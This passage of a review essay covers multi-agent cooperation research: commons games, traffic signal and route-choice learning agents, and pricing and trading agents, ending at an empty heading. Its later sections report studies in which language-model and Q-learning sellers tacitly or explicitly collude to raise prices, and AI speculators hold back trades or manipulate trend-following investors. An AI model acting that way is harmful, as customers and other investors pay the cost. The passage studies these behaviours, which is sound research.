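In all of these experiments the agents lost only points. Nobody has tested whether agents' records in such games predict what they do with real budgets in a live system. Real stakes could make agents more or less cooperative, since owners would watch them more closely but also push them harder for results.

A language model might also recognise a famous experiment and imitate the human behaviour described in the literature. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told their agents that they were in a public goods game. To check whether this mattered, they rewrote the instructions as a story for Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, and the main patterns remained. This rules out one simple explanation, but there was still no real money at stake.

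At least one real failure has had the structure of these games. Willis and colleagues cite programs collecting training data for language models, which downloaded so heavily from small code-hosting sites that some of the sites went down. Each program gained by downloading more, but when a site went down, all of them lost a source. No one had tested the programs for cooperation beforehand, so the case can't show whether a good result in a game would have carried over to real use.

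### Are the games too simple to predict anything?

Kumar and colleagues tested fairly directly the objection that a game with two moves and a payoff table leaves out nearly everything that matters in a real system. After playing the six games, the same 41 models worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports, with all the teams drawing on one budget. Over 17,388 runs, behaviour in the games predicted the results of this work, even after the researchers allowed for model size and scores on standard tests of ability. Models that took more from a shared pool in a game about team production later wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports.

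Behaviour in the games therefore helps predict how models work in a team, but the more generous models were not consistently better teammates. Models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, though of higher quality. Those that made more effort in the weakest-link game were slightly more accurate but finished less of the work. These results are good evidence that the games should not be dismissed. But the teams had a common goal and no agent could profit at another's expense, so the study is poor evidence about whether a model would cooperate when it could gain by not doing so.

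A failure in a simple game is usually still a warning, because an agent that overfishes a lake when it knows the rules and can see the stock is unlikely to manage better when both are unclear. But simple games can also leave out what helps people cooperate. For example, *Theory of Scene* removed the discussion between rounds from GovSim, and players in many of these games have no courts, contracts or lasting reputations. Failure in such games is a warning about systems that also lack these things.

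A simple cooperation game is a fairly close model of some real systems. Willis and colleagues describe one in which AI assistants with different owners share an online service with limited capacity. The assistants don't know each other, can't negotiate, and act too often for their owners to approve each request. If agents fail the game, the operator has good reason to add limits before letting them use such a system. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the agents might still fail with different partners, payoffs or numbers of players.

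## Traffic: when every signal or car has its own reward

Road traffic poses two problems for learning agents. A city that owns all its signals can give them a shared reward, such as less delay across the network, but must still get them to coordinate. Cars that choose their own routes have separate rewards because each owner wants a short trip, and a route that is quick for one car can slow down many others. Better software in each car doesn't remove this social dilemma.

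### Two roads and a toll

Suppose two roads lead from a suburb to the city centre. The first always takes 60 minutes. The second is more direct but easily congested, and takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of drivers using it. (The economist Arthur Pigou described a similar case in 1920.) While anyone is still on the first road, the second is quicker, so drivers keep switching until everyone is on the second road and the trip takes 60 minutes. Traffic engineers call this kind of Nash equilibrium a user equilibrium.

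A planner could do better. The average time over all drivers is

60(1 − x) + 60x · x = 60 − 60x + 60x²

which is lowest at x = 0.5. Half the drivers then take 60 minutes and half take 30, for an average of 45. Nobody is worse off than before, but the split doesn't last, because each driver on the first road could save almost 30 minutes by switching.

A toll on the second road worth 30 minutes of a driver's time makes the split last. The travel time and toll on that road together are equivalent to 60x + 30 minutes, which matches the first road's 60 when x = 0.5. The toll equals the delay that one more driver causes. With N drivers, an extra car on the second road adds 60/N minutes to the trip of each of the N/2 drivers already there, or 30 minutes in total. Since either road now takes the equivalent of 60 minutes from each driver, drivers gain only if the city spends the revenue on them or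 hands it back. If it divides the money equally, each driver is better off by the equivalent of 15 minutes.

A company that rewards its cars for the fleet's average time accounts for the delay they cause one another. It adds cars to the second road only until the time one more car saves, 60 − 60x, equals the delay that car causes the rest of the fleet. With n equal fleets, that delay is 60x/n, so x settles at n/(n + 1).

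| Who chooses the routes | Share on the second road | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One owner for all cars | 50% | 45 minutes |
| Two equal fleets | 67% | 46.7 minutes |
| Ten equal fleets | 91% | 55 minutes |
| Every car for itself | 100% | 60 minutes |
| One fleet with 40% of the cars, the rest for themselves | 80% | 50.4 minutes |

In the last case, the fleet sends half its cars down each road. Its passengers average 54 minutes, while everyone else takes 48. The company has cut travel times from 60 minutes without any toll, but people outside the fleet save twice as much time as its own passengers do on average. Passengers sent down the first road could save 12 minutes by leaving the fleet, so a company that competes for passengers may not be able to keep splitting its cars this way.

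The right toll also depends on who owns the cars. Two equal fleets each already count half the delay they cause, so they need a toll of only 15 minutes. A toll of 30 would leave just a third of the cars on the second road and bring the average back to 46.7 minutes, no better than with no toll.

### Learning vehicles choose routes

Learning vehicles have done worse in simulations. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for urban routing, also gave automated cars a 40% share. It simulated the small French town of St. Arnoult, the larger town of Provins and the German city of Ingolstadt, with between 222 and 1,035 drivers. The drivers first spent 200 simulated days settling on routes. The 40% then switched to automated routing and trained for 6,000 simulated days, while the other drivers kept the habits they had learned. Two of the four learning methods based each car's reward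 on its own travel time, and the other two based it on the travel time of the whole fleet.

QMIX, which uses a shared reward, was the only method that ever beat the human drivers, and it did so in two of three runs in St. Arnoult and in none elsewhere. The much simpler rule of always taking the route that would be quickest on empty roads gave the fleet a shorter average time than any learning method in all three places.

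This is poor evidence that the cars were too selfish, because the ones with individual rewards were bad at pursuing even their own reward. They took longer than ordinary drivers who were also choosing for themselves. Akman and colleagues point to the known instability of many agents learning at once, where each car's experience goes out of date as the others change their behaviour.

A reward shared by a fleet of cars can still leave out the other people on the road, as it did in St. Arnoult. In the best run there, the fleet's average travel time fell by about two seconds, from 3.15 to 3.12 minutes, but the remaining human drivers took about six seconds longer, and the average over everyone rose to 3.20 minutes. The researchers report that human travel times rose in every case, although in Ingolstadt the averages hardly moved. The simulated people couldn't change their routes in response to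 the fleet, as real drivers would, and there was only one fleet.

### How a signal learns

A signal agent typically observes how many vehicles are in each lane, which movements have a green light and how long they have had it. It then chooses which movements to let through next. Its reward is usually the negative of a measure of delay or queue length.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (March 2026), Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues trained such agents for one simulated junction. Each agent chose among eight pairs of movements that don't conflict. The software blocked any choice that would cut short a minimum green or skip the clearance interval between greens, so the agent could not learn to break those rules. The reward was minus the total delay of all vehicles approaching the junction. The researchers compared the agents with actuated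 control, the prevailing practice, in which detectors extend or end a green light according to fixed rules.

On a traffic pattern from their training, the agents cut average delay by 11% to 32% compared with the actuated signal, depending on the movement, even though the researchers had tuned that signal for the pattern. The researchers then changed where vehicles came from and where they were going. An agent trained on one pattern still did well on a similar one, but on the most different pattern it delayed eastbound traffic more than the actuated signal did. Another agent, trained on three patterns, beat the actuated signal on most movements in that most different pattern.

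The exceptions were two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each, where vehicles waited slightly longer. The researchers suggest that these light flows may get less priority because the reward counts total delay. If so, the agent was doing what it was rewarded for, and a city that wanted to protect people on quiet side streets would have to change the reward.

### When a signal passes its queue on

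The choice of reward matters even more with several junctions. Suppose signal A can use its next green light to release either 10 cars towards signal B, where traffic is at a standstill, or 8 cars from a side street onto an open road. If A's reward counts only its own queue, releasing the 10 cars scores higher. But those cars join the queue at B, so the number waiting in the network stays the same, whereas the other choice would have reduced it by 8. An agent that optimises for long-term reward might learn to avoid this if the queue at B eventually blocked A's exit, but by then the congestion would already have spread.

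*CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by also counting the queues on the roads leading out of a junction, which are the queues leading into its neighbours. Releasing the 10 cars towards B then gains A nothing, because A's queue falls by 10 and B's rises by 10. Clearing the side street still gains A 8. Each signal also receives information from its immediate neighbours and learns how much weight to give each one. In simulations of up to 196 junctions, this system produced shorter average travel times than other learning methods. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the change in reward contributed.

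Developers can also give agents more information during training than they will have in operation. Many methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. A central critic uses data from every junction, which helps each agent learn how its neighbours affect its results. After training, each signal runs without the critic and acts on what it can observe nearby.

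Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, tested this in March on a digital copy of five neighbouring junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan. The signals keep a fixed order of greens, as drivers expect, and each agent lengthens or shortens the next green by up to 8 seconds. The researchers trained all the agents on a morning peak hour with about 4,800 vehicles, then tested them on that hour and on a late-evening hour with about 1,800. In some versions, they also randomly varied the proportions of turning traffic during training so that the agents could not memorise a timetable.

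| Control method | Average travel time, peak | Average travel time, evening |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 384 seconds | 129 seconds |
| MaxPressure, a hand-written rule that balances queues | 266 seconds | 127 seconds |
| Learned, constant turning proportions | 250 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Learned, varied turning proportions | 231 seconds | 124 seconds |
| The same, without a central critic | 298 seconds | 134 seconds |

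Without the central critic, the learned signals did worse than the hand-written rule in both periods. Without varied training, they did worse than the fixed timetable in the evening. Varied training reduced average waiting time by 12% in the evening but increased it by 7% at the peak, even though travel times fell. Huang and colleagues designed the system for real streets but tested it only in a simulator.

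Signals trained with a central critic can still have separate rewards. In *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025) used a central critic for a simulated corridor of seven junctions and rewarded each signal for reducing delay at its own junction. Compared with the real corridor's signal plan, travel times were 2% shorter in the main direction and 24% shorter in the other. Local rewards can therefore work, at least on one road and with traffic close to what the agents trained on. The researchers tested volumes only 5% higher and 10% lower than in training.

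### From the simulator to the street

Simulators leave out much of what happens at a real junction, even when they use real data. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), for example, takes its vehicle counts and road layout from a junction in Kuwait, but assumes that nobody runs a red light and leaves field tests to future work.

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested which differences matter most by training signals in one simulator and moving them to another that stood in for the real world. They used ten road networks from five places in the United States, Germany and China, and changed one of four things at a time: what the sensors reported, how the signals carried out commands, how drivers behaved, or what the road authority wanted.

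Every kind of change made the signals perform worse, and delayed commands did the most damage. Real controllers often count down before a light changes, and the tested delays ranged from 20 to 60 seconds. The damage also tended to be greater on congested networks, where a city would most want help.

They then tried 18 fixes. Predicting what the junction will look like when a command takes effect largely fixed the problem of delayed commands, even when the delay was as long as 60 seconds and the methods assumed 20. Fixes for faulty sensors and different driving behaviour were much less dependable, since a method that helped on one network could do harm on another. When detectors failed completely, even the best fix tended to leave traffic worse off than no fix.

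The change in what the authority wants is the most relevant to trust. A signal may be trained to cut delay for a city that later also cares about emissions, collisions or fairness between roads. Of the three methods built for this problem, only one improved on leaving the original controller unchanged. That method couldn't have done worse, because it kept the original controller as one of its options.

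These tests identify kinds of mismatch that can cause trouble, but they compared one simulator with another, so they can't show how large the losses would be on real streets.

### What has run on real roads

According to Kwesiga and colleagues, widely used adaptive signal systems such as SCATS and SCOOT adjust their timings with traffic-flow models and detector data rather than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has been used on at least one public road, Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, first in cars and later to set speed limits.

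The work on cars began with an experiment on a circular track. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), people drove 21 or 22 vehicles around a single lane 260 metres long. Waves of braking formed without any obstacle, and one computer-controlled car was enough to damp them. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) recounts that the waves returned when that car went back to human driving.

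In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tried the idea on I-24 with 100 automated vehicles. The organisers expected these to make up 1% to 3% of the traffic, so each would have 30 to 100 human drivers around it. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) says that the cars had cruise controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and that the team reported smoother traffic and lower energy use for all drivers. But *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) says the trial used various control algorithms, and its evidence of a car dissipating a stop-and-go wave comes from a controller based on an explicit model of traffic. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a fuel saving of over 15% with a learned controller, but this is a numerical result for conditions with large stop-and-go waves. The trial therefore supports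 the claim that a few cars can smooth traffic more strongly than the claim that learned controllers are the best way to do it.

A longer and better-documented use of learning followed on I-24. Since 8 March 2024, speed limits on overhead signs along 17 miles of the motorway have been set by 67 learning agents (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a ... Variable Speed Limit Control System*). Every 30 seconds, each agent chooses a limit between 30 and 70 miles an hour, using the speed and density of nearby traffic and the limit planned for the next sign ahead. The agents trained in a simulator. An earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), measured how far the simulation differed from real traffic data and found that the agents coped with the difference.

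The engineers did not rely on the agents to coordinate. Regulations allow the speed limit to drop by at most 10 miles an hour from one sign to the next. The reward encouraged smooth slowdowns, but agents might still break the rule, so the software removes any choice that would. Further checks keep the limits close to actual traffic speeds and below the legal maximum. In the headline figure, the agents' choices took effect unchanged up to 98% of the time, but this excludes signs with a lower legal maximum. Across all signs, the figures were 81% in one direction and 87% in the other.

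On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the learned system correctly warned of slow traffic ahead in 88.6% of cases. The older rule-based system, which ran on the same data without controlling the signs, did so in 74.4%. Both systems gave false warnings at about the same low rate. The learned system responded to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, while the older one took just over two minutes.

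The evidence on crashes is weaker. In the year after variable limits began in June 2023, there were 15.8 crashes a month at times when the system had lowered the limit, down from 18.4 a month the year before at times when it would have lowered it. Crashes at other times rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. The published reduction of 26% appears to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier one, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. But the rule-based system set the limits for more than eight months of that year, so these figures can't show what the learning added.

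### Which uses depend on cooperation

Signals and speed limits under a single authority mainly need ordinary engineering assurance. The authority sets every reward, so it can remove any reward a controller would gain by worsening traffic at a neighbouring junction. It then has to make sure that the controllers cope with unusual traffic, failed sensors and delayed commands, and that a simple plan takes over when they don't. It also has to decide whose delays count. *Sim2Signal*, for instance, covers only vehicles, so a signal that performed well by its measures could still keep pedestrians waiting.

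Signals in different towns are a harder case, even if they run identical software. If A and B are on opposite sides of a town boundary, A's town gains by sending its 10 cars across, and counting B's queue in A's reward would be a concession to B's town. The towns could agree on a joint reward, or count the vehicles each sends over and pay for the difference. Without such an agreement, B's town would be relying on A's to act against its own interest.

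Cars that smooth traffic may need little cooperation if steadier driving also saves their owners fuel. But if it makes passengers' trips longer, owners have a reason to switch the smoothing off, and everyone behind them then loses the benefit.

Route choice by competing fleets depends most on cooperation, and the experiments so far give no reason to expect the cars to cooperate on their own. A toll can remove much of the need to trust them, provided the authority can see which vehicles use which road and knows roughly how many belong to each fleet. The authority would also need to measure everyone's travel times, because in St. Arnoult the fleet's own results showed a small success while the average trip in the town got longer.

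## Pricing and trading: when agents cooperate against the customer

Shoppers depend on sellers competing with one another, whereas drivers on a congested road mostly gain when the cars around them cooperate. Trusting pricing agents therefore requires assurance that they will not cooperate with one another.

The conditions that optimists hope for, such as patience and visible moves, are warning signs in pricing because they help sellers hold a supracompetitive price, meaning one above what independent competition would produce. When sellers do this without any agreement, simply by reacting to each other's prices, economists call it tacit collusion.

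### Two sellers, two prices

Suppose A and B sell similar products that cost 1 a unit to supply. Each day, each of them sells

10 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price)

units. If B charges r, A's profit at price p is (p − 1)(10 − 2p + r), which is highest at p = (12 + r) / 4. Both sellers are charging their best price at the same time only when both charge 4. Each then sells 6 units and earns 18 a day. That is the competitive outcome, and the Nash equilibrium of a single day.

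A single owner of both shops would charge 5.5, sell 4.5 units and earn 20.25 at each shop. But if B charges 5.5 and A cuts its price to 4, A sells 7.5 units and earns 22.50, while B earns 13.50.

| | B charges 5.5 | B charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 5.5** | A earns 20.25, B earns 20.25 | A earns 13.50, B earns 22.50 |
| **A charges 4** | A earns 22.50, B earns 13.50 | A earns 18, B earns 18 |

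These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, with 5.5 as the cooperative move. If both sellers start at 5.5 and answer any cut by charging 4 for ever, the threshold for patience follows in the same way as before:

δ ≥ (22.50 − 20.25) / (22.50 − 18) = 0.5

(A seller free to choose any price would undercut to 4.375 and earn 22.78, which raises the threshold slightly, to 0.53.)

Customers lose much more than the sellers gain. At a price of 5.5, they buy 9 units a day from the two shops instead of 12. They pay 1.50 more for each of those units, or 13.50 in total, and lose another 2.25 in benefit from the 3 units they no longer buy. The sellers' joint profit rises by only 4.50.

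Sellers can also settle for less than the full amount. If A's only alternative is again a cut to 4, the two can hold any price p between 4 and 5.5 as long as δ ≥ (p − 4) / 3. A price of 4.50 needs a δ of just 0.17, so even rather impatient agents could overcharge a little. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that in markets of this kind a higher price always takes more patience. It also covers the case where a seller notices its rival's cut only with probability ρ. With the numbers here, the threshold then becomes 1 / (1 + ρ). The same formula made poor monitoring look dangerous in the sceptics' case, but in a market poor monitoring protects the customer because it makes overcharging harder to sustain.

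### Sellers that learn by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents used the kind of update rule that DeepMind used in 2017, but with a table of estimates instead of a neural network. They consistently learned for themselves, without communicating, to charge prices above the competitive level. If one agent cut its price, its rivals punished it for a limited time, and prices then gradually returned to the high level. The result also held when costs or demand differed between sellers, when the number of sellers changed, and under various kinds of uncertainty.

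Later researchers have mostly reused this market. Customers divide their purchases among similar products, buy more of the cheaper ones, and sometimes buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to supply. With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.92.

One practical doubt about the result is that the agents learn slowly. Calvano and colleagues treated learning as finished only when an agent's preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which is more than 270 years if each round is a day. A firm would have to train such an agent in a simulator and hope that the real market resembled it.

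A deeper doubt is whether the agents collude at all. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, a study from Pusan National University, Lee (2026) reviews work arguing that high prices can come from too little exploration. An agent that stops experimenting before it has properly tested a price cut may keep its price high because it hasn't learned whether the cut would be profitable, even if no rival would punish it. Customers pay the same either way, but better learning would fix this problem, whereas it might make collusion sustained by punishment more reliable.

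Other learning methods often compete. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven of them, in every pairing, in a more competitive market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Competition there should push prices down almost to cost, and after ten million rounds it had done so in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve a method called UCB. UCB adds a bonus to prices it has seldom tried, and two UCB agents kept their prices close to the maximum allowed. So Calvano's result is real, but it depends on the learning method and the market.

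### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training. In an early experiment, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4, now a very old model, into Calvano's market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the design and repeats part of the experiment. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw up to 100 past rounds of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of colluding or retaliating. Prices still rose quickly and consistently above the competitive level.

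How far prices rose depended on a few words in the agents' instructions. One version stressed not undermining profitability, while another pointed out that a seller can sell more by undercutting its competitor. Agents given the first version charged substantially more, sometimes above the price that would have maximised their joint profit. The researchers showed that these agents already understood that lower prices sell more, so the second version seems to have changed what agents focused on.

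The agents' notes often warned against starting a price war. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, so the researchers tested whether the notes affected prices. They went back to earlier points in finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and restarted the market. Prices were significantly higher as a result. Agents also tended to raise prices after their rival raised them and cut prices after their rival cut them, which is consistent with reward and punishment.

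Garra's own runs used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first version of the instructions, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the joint-profit level in only about 5%. With the second version, the average price was below the competitive level. The effect of the wording therefore carried over to this model much better than the size of the overcharge did.

Agents that can talk to each other may not need subtle ways to collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one offered to "coordinate who covers which niches" with its competitors, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed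 on minimum prices.

When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public price board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. However, identical prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum, because sellers with equal costs can also reach the same price by competing hard. Knowing how far the matched price was above the wholesale price would settle the question. The result does show that banning private messages leaves agents another way to coordinate, since sellers have to publish their prices to sell anything.

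### What breaks collusion, and what doesn't

Most of these experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself. Keppo and colleagues asked what happens when the sellers differ. They used an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and set its patience in the instructions, with a δ of either 0.95 or 0. The agents didn't know the demand formula. The researchers ran each set-up ten times, for at most 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run early once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

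| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Two patient, 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | never |
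| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% | never |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | never |

Unequal patience weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. An agent with a δ of 0 ignores future profits, so the threat of a price war does not deter it. Yet prices stayed 10% above the competitive level, perhaps because even a seller that maximises only its current profit charges more when its rival does. In the two-seller example, its best reply to a price of 5.5 is 4.375 rather than 4. In a run that Keppo and colleagues examined closely, the patient agent kept its price at about 1.65 and the impatient one kept its price at 1.60.

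Unequal data weakened collusion slightly more. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices settled on 1.60 and stayed there. The better-informed agent first tried charging more, got no response, and then undercut to 1.55. A seller that can't see a price cut can't punish it, so its rival has little to lose by undercutting. The US government's case against RealPage, which involved pricing software that used competitors' private data, rested on the related argument that sharing such data helps sellers keep prices high.

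When the agents were of unequal size, prices took more than twice as long to settle but ended almost as high as for two equal agents. The patience threshold may explain why they still ended high. It depends on how much each seller values the future and whether it can see its rival's price, and both agents were patient and fully informed. The difference in size may even have helped them agree on a price. In one run, the larger agent kept its price fairly steady at around 1.82 for the first 344 rounds, while the smaller one experimented more and gradually came to follow its lead. Once the smaller agent had committed to 1.80 or more, the larger one dropped to 1.75 and gained a little extra business without starting a price war.

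Keppo and colleagues measure every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join, so the rows with more sellers need correcting. Lee gives 1.33 for four sellers, and the same demand formula gives about 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five. Against those prices, three agents overcharged by 46%, four by 23% and five by 15%. Adding sellers beyond three still reduced the overcharge, but the group of five was not close to the competitive price. The figures for five agents and for the two rows with Q-learners also use the lowest price any agent charged in the last round, so they probably understate what the average customer paid.

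Three agents did better for themselves than two. Their price of 2.00 maximises joint profit for three sellers in this market, and it may have been easy to settle on because it is a round number.

The paper's title calls collusion fragile, which fairly describes most of the runs with the DeepSeek model but fits the runs with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, less well. In the GPT-5-mini runs, two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. The overcharge was smaller but still large when the agents differed, at 36% with unequal patience and 42% with unequal data.

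GPT-5-mini was probably not colluding skilfully, though. Its 57% overcharge put the price at 2.31, far above the 1.92 that would have maximised the agents' joint profit. According to the demand formula, two sellers charging 2.31 each earn only about 7% more than they would by competing. Impatient GPT-5-mini agents made the opposite mistake and charged 1.05, barely above cost. Customers can evidently pay collusive prices, or more, even when the sellers have not worked out a good collusive strategy.

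### Telling agents not to collude

Keppo and colleagues also told the agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, and prices set by two patient GPT-5-mini agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04. Instructions had much less effect in other experiments. A written warning reduced overcharging in Garra's runs but didn't end it, and a written ban made little difference overall in the Cournot market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested. Whether an instruction works seems to depend on the model and the market, and an owner who profits from high prices has little reason to write one.

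Garra also tried two measures that don't rely on the agents to obey. The first subtracted expected damages from an agent's profit, in proportion to the likely harm from overcharging. This brought prices close to the competitive level even with the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The second added a seller that set its prices at random, which had the strongest effect of all. Both measures left the agents trying to maximise profit, as supporters of the third position would recommend, but made overcharging less profitable.

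### Markets with mixed agents

Real competitors may buy their software from different companies. Two papers from October 2026 suggest that this mixture protects customers only sometimes.

Lee put four sellers in Calvano's market and ran each on one of four cheap models, with reasoning at its lowest setting. The sellers played 200 rounds in all eleven combinations that Lee tested, from four copies of one model to one of each. With four copies, the sellers captured the following shares of the extra profit available from perfect collusion:

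| Four copies of | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 Nano | none |

GPT-5 Nano's result was no bargain for customers. Its prices drifted so high that sales collapsed, and they never settled.

Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Collusion depended on which models were in the mixture. Gemini opened at the highest price, and markets with Gemini were more collusive than the uniform markets of the models involved. Claude opened lower and cut its price when its rivals did, which made its mixtures less collusive. Two GPT-5 Nano sellers were enough to keep any market from settling. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market.

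Gemini raised the price but didn't profit most from it. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The other sellers priced a few cents below Gemini, which responded to only about one in five new undercuts. The two-seller example shows why a leader might tolerate this. If A charges 5.5 and B charges 5.3, A earns 19.35 and B earns 21.07, but A still earns more than the 18 it would get in a price war. Real sellers may therefore tolerate a good deal of undercutting that the grim-trigger strategy would punish for ever, and a regulator that looked only for the most profitable firm would misidentify the leader.

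One of Keppo and colleagues' suggestions is to encourage competing firms to use different algorithms. Lee's result also limits what regulators can expect from this. Pairing a language model with a Q-learner kept prices from settling, but those two differ far more than language models from rival companies do.

Bichler and colleagues varied how a seller uses its model. In one set-up, the model received a raw list of recent prices, including its rival's, and set one price every round. In the other, it received a summary every 25 rounds and returned a set of probabilities, which ordinary software used to draw the prices in between. A business could plausibly choose either, though the second is much cheaper. Two agents using the first set-up kept prices high even though every customer bought from the cheapest seller, while two using the second moved towards the competitive price. An inspector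 who checked only the model and its instructions could therefore miss that the set-up determined whether prices stayed high.

Bichler and his co-authors also found a pattern they call "anchor-and-harvest", in which an agent of the first kind faces one that can't see its rival's prices. The first sets a high price, and the second learns to charge less while still making a profit. The first occasionally cuts its price briefly to win sales, then raises it again. Prices never settle, so a test for stable, matching prices would miss this pattern, even though both sellers can keep their prices above cost throughout.

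Firms may have good reason to adopt such agents anyway, because language models earned more than standard learning methods that were still exploring. Most of that advantage disappeared against learners that could work out what every price would have earned.

### Traders who hold back

In financial markets, agents cooperate by trading less. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at 100 is worth 112. Every share they buy raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price. If each does the best it can given what the other buys, each buys 4 shares, the price reaches 108, and each earns 4 × 4 = 16. If each buys only 3, the price stops at 106 and each earns 3 × 6 = 18. A speculator that buys 4 while the other buys 3 earns 20. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and the patience threshold is again 0.5. Cooperation also keeps the price further from the share's true value, so other investors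 learn less from the price.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several speculators know what an asset is worth. They trade against "noise traders", whose orders have nothing to do with the asset's value, and against investors who respond to its price but not to information about it. A market maker sets the price. The researchers used simple Q-learning agents as the speculators, and these agents took into account only the previous period's value and price. In a wide range of conditions, the agents learned to trade less aggressively without communicating, and they earned more than they would have by competing.

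The trading agents learned to collude in two ways. The first arose when there was little noise and prices were not too closely tied to the asset's value, so an unusual price movement was a good sign that some agent had traded too much. The agents learned to respond by trading aggressively, which cut everyone's profits, and the threat of this response deterred each of them from trading too much.

When there was a lot of noise, prices revealed too little for that. Aggressive trading sometimes led to a large loss through bad luck, and an agent that had suffered one tended to abandon the strategy, so it got no further experience that could correct its low estimate. Good luck had no such lasting effect, because an agent kept using a strategy that had done well and its estimate fell back to a realistic level. All the agents therefore became too cautious, which happened to raise their joint profits.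 Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, calls the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of noise, the agents did not collude.

Dou and colleagues distinguished collusion by threat from collusion by mistake by changing the conditions. Greater patience increased the first but hardly affected the second, while more noise weakened the first and strengthened the second. This suggests that both sides in the dispute over Calvano's agents may be describing real behaviour that occurs under different conditions.

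All the speculators ran the same algorithm with the same settings, which helps both kinds of collusion. The researchers argue that no speculator would switch to a better algorithm, because the others would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. But this assumes that the firms would show restraint, which is what needs explaining. The first firm to upgrade would gain until its rivals caught up, so upgrading looks like another social dilemma, and firms competing for profit would probably defect by upgrading.

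In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a reasonable point about ordinary usage, and Bichler and colleagues avoid the word for a similar reason. But the investors on the other side of the trades still lose money, whether or not the behaviour is called collusion.

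A follow-up study, Dou's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), gives the agents the ability to plan and adds investors who follow trends, buying because a price has risen and selling because it has fallen. After good news, the speculators buy together and push the price above what the asset is worth. The trend followers then buy in, and the speculators sell before the price comes back down. Knowledge at Wharton's account, *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026), describes this as a way informed AI speculators could manipulate trend followers.

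This scheme is harder to sustain than a high price. Once the asset is badly overpriced, each speculator gains by selling before the others do, so all of them are tempted to abandon the plan just when it is about to pay off. And if no large bubble forms, the speculators have little profit to withhold from one that cheats. The planning agents still coordinated, using a more elaborate set of price triggers, most clearly when trend following was strong. The resulting rise and reversal made prices more volatile, which can harm people who never traded with the speculators.

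### Evidence from real markets

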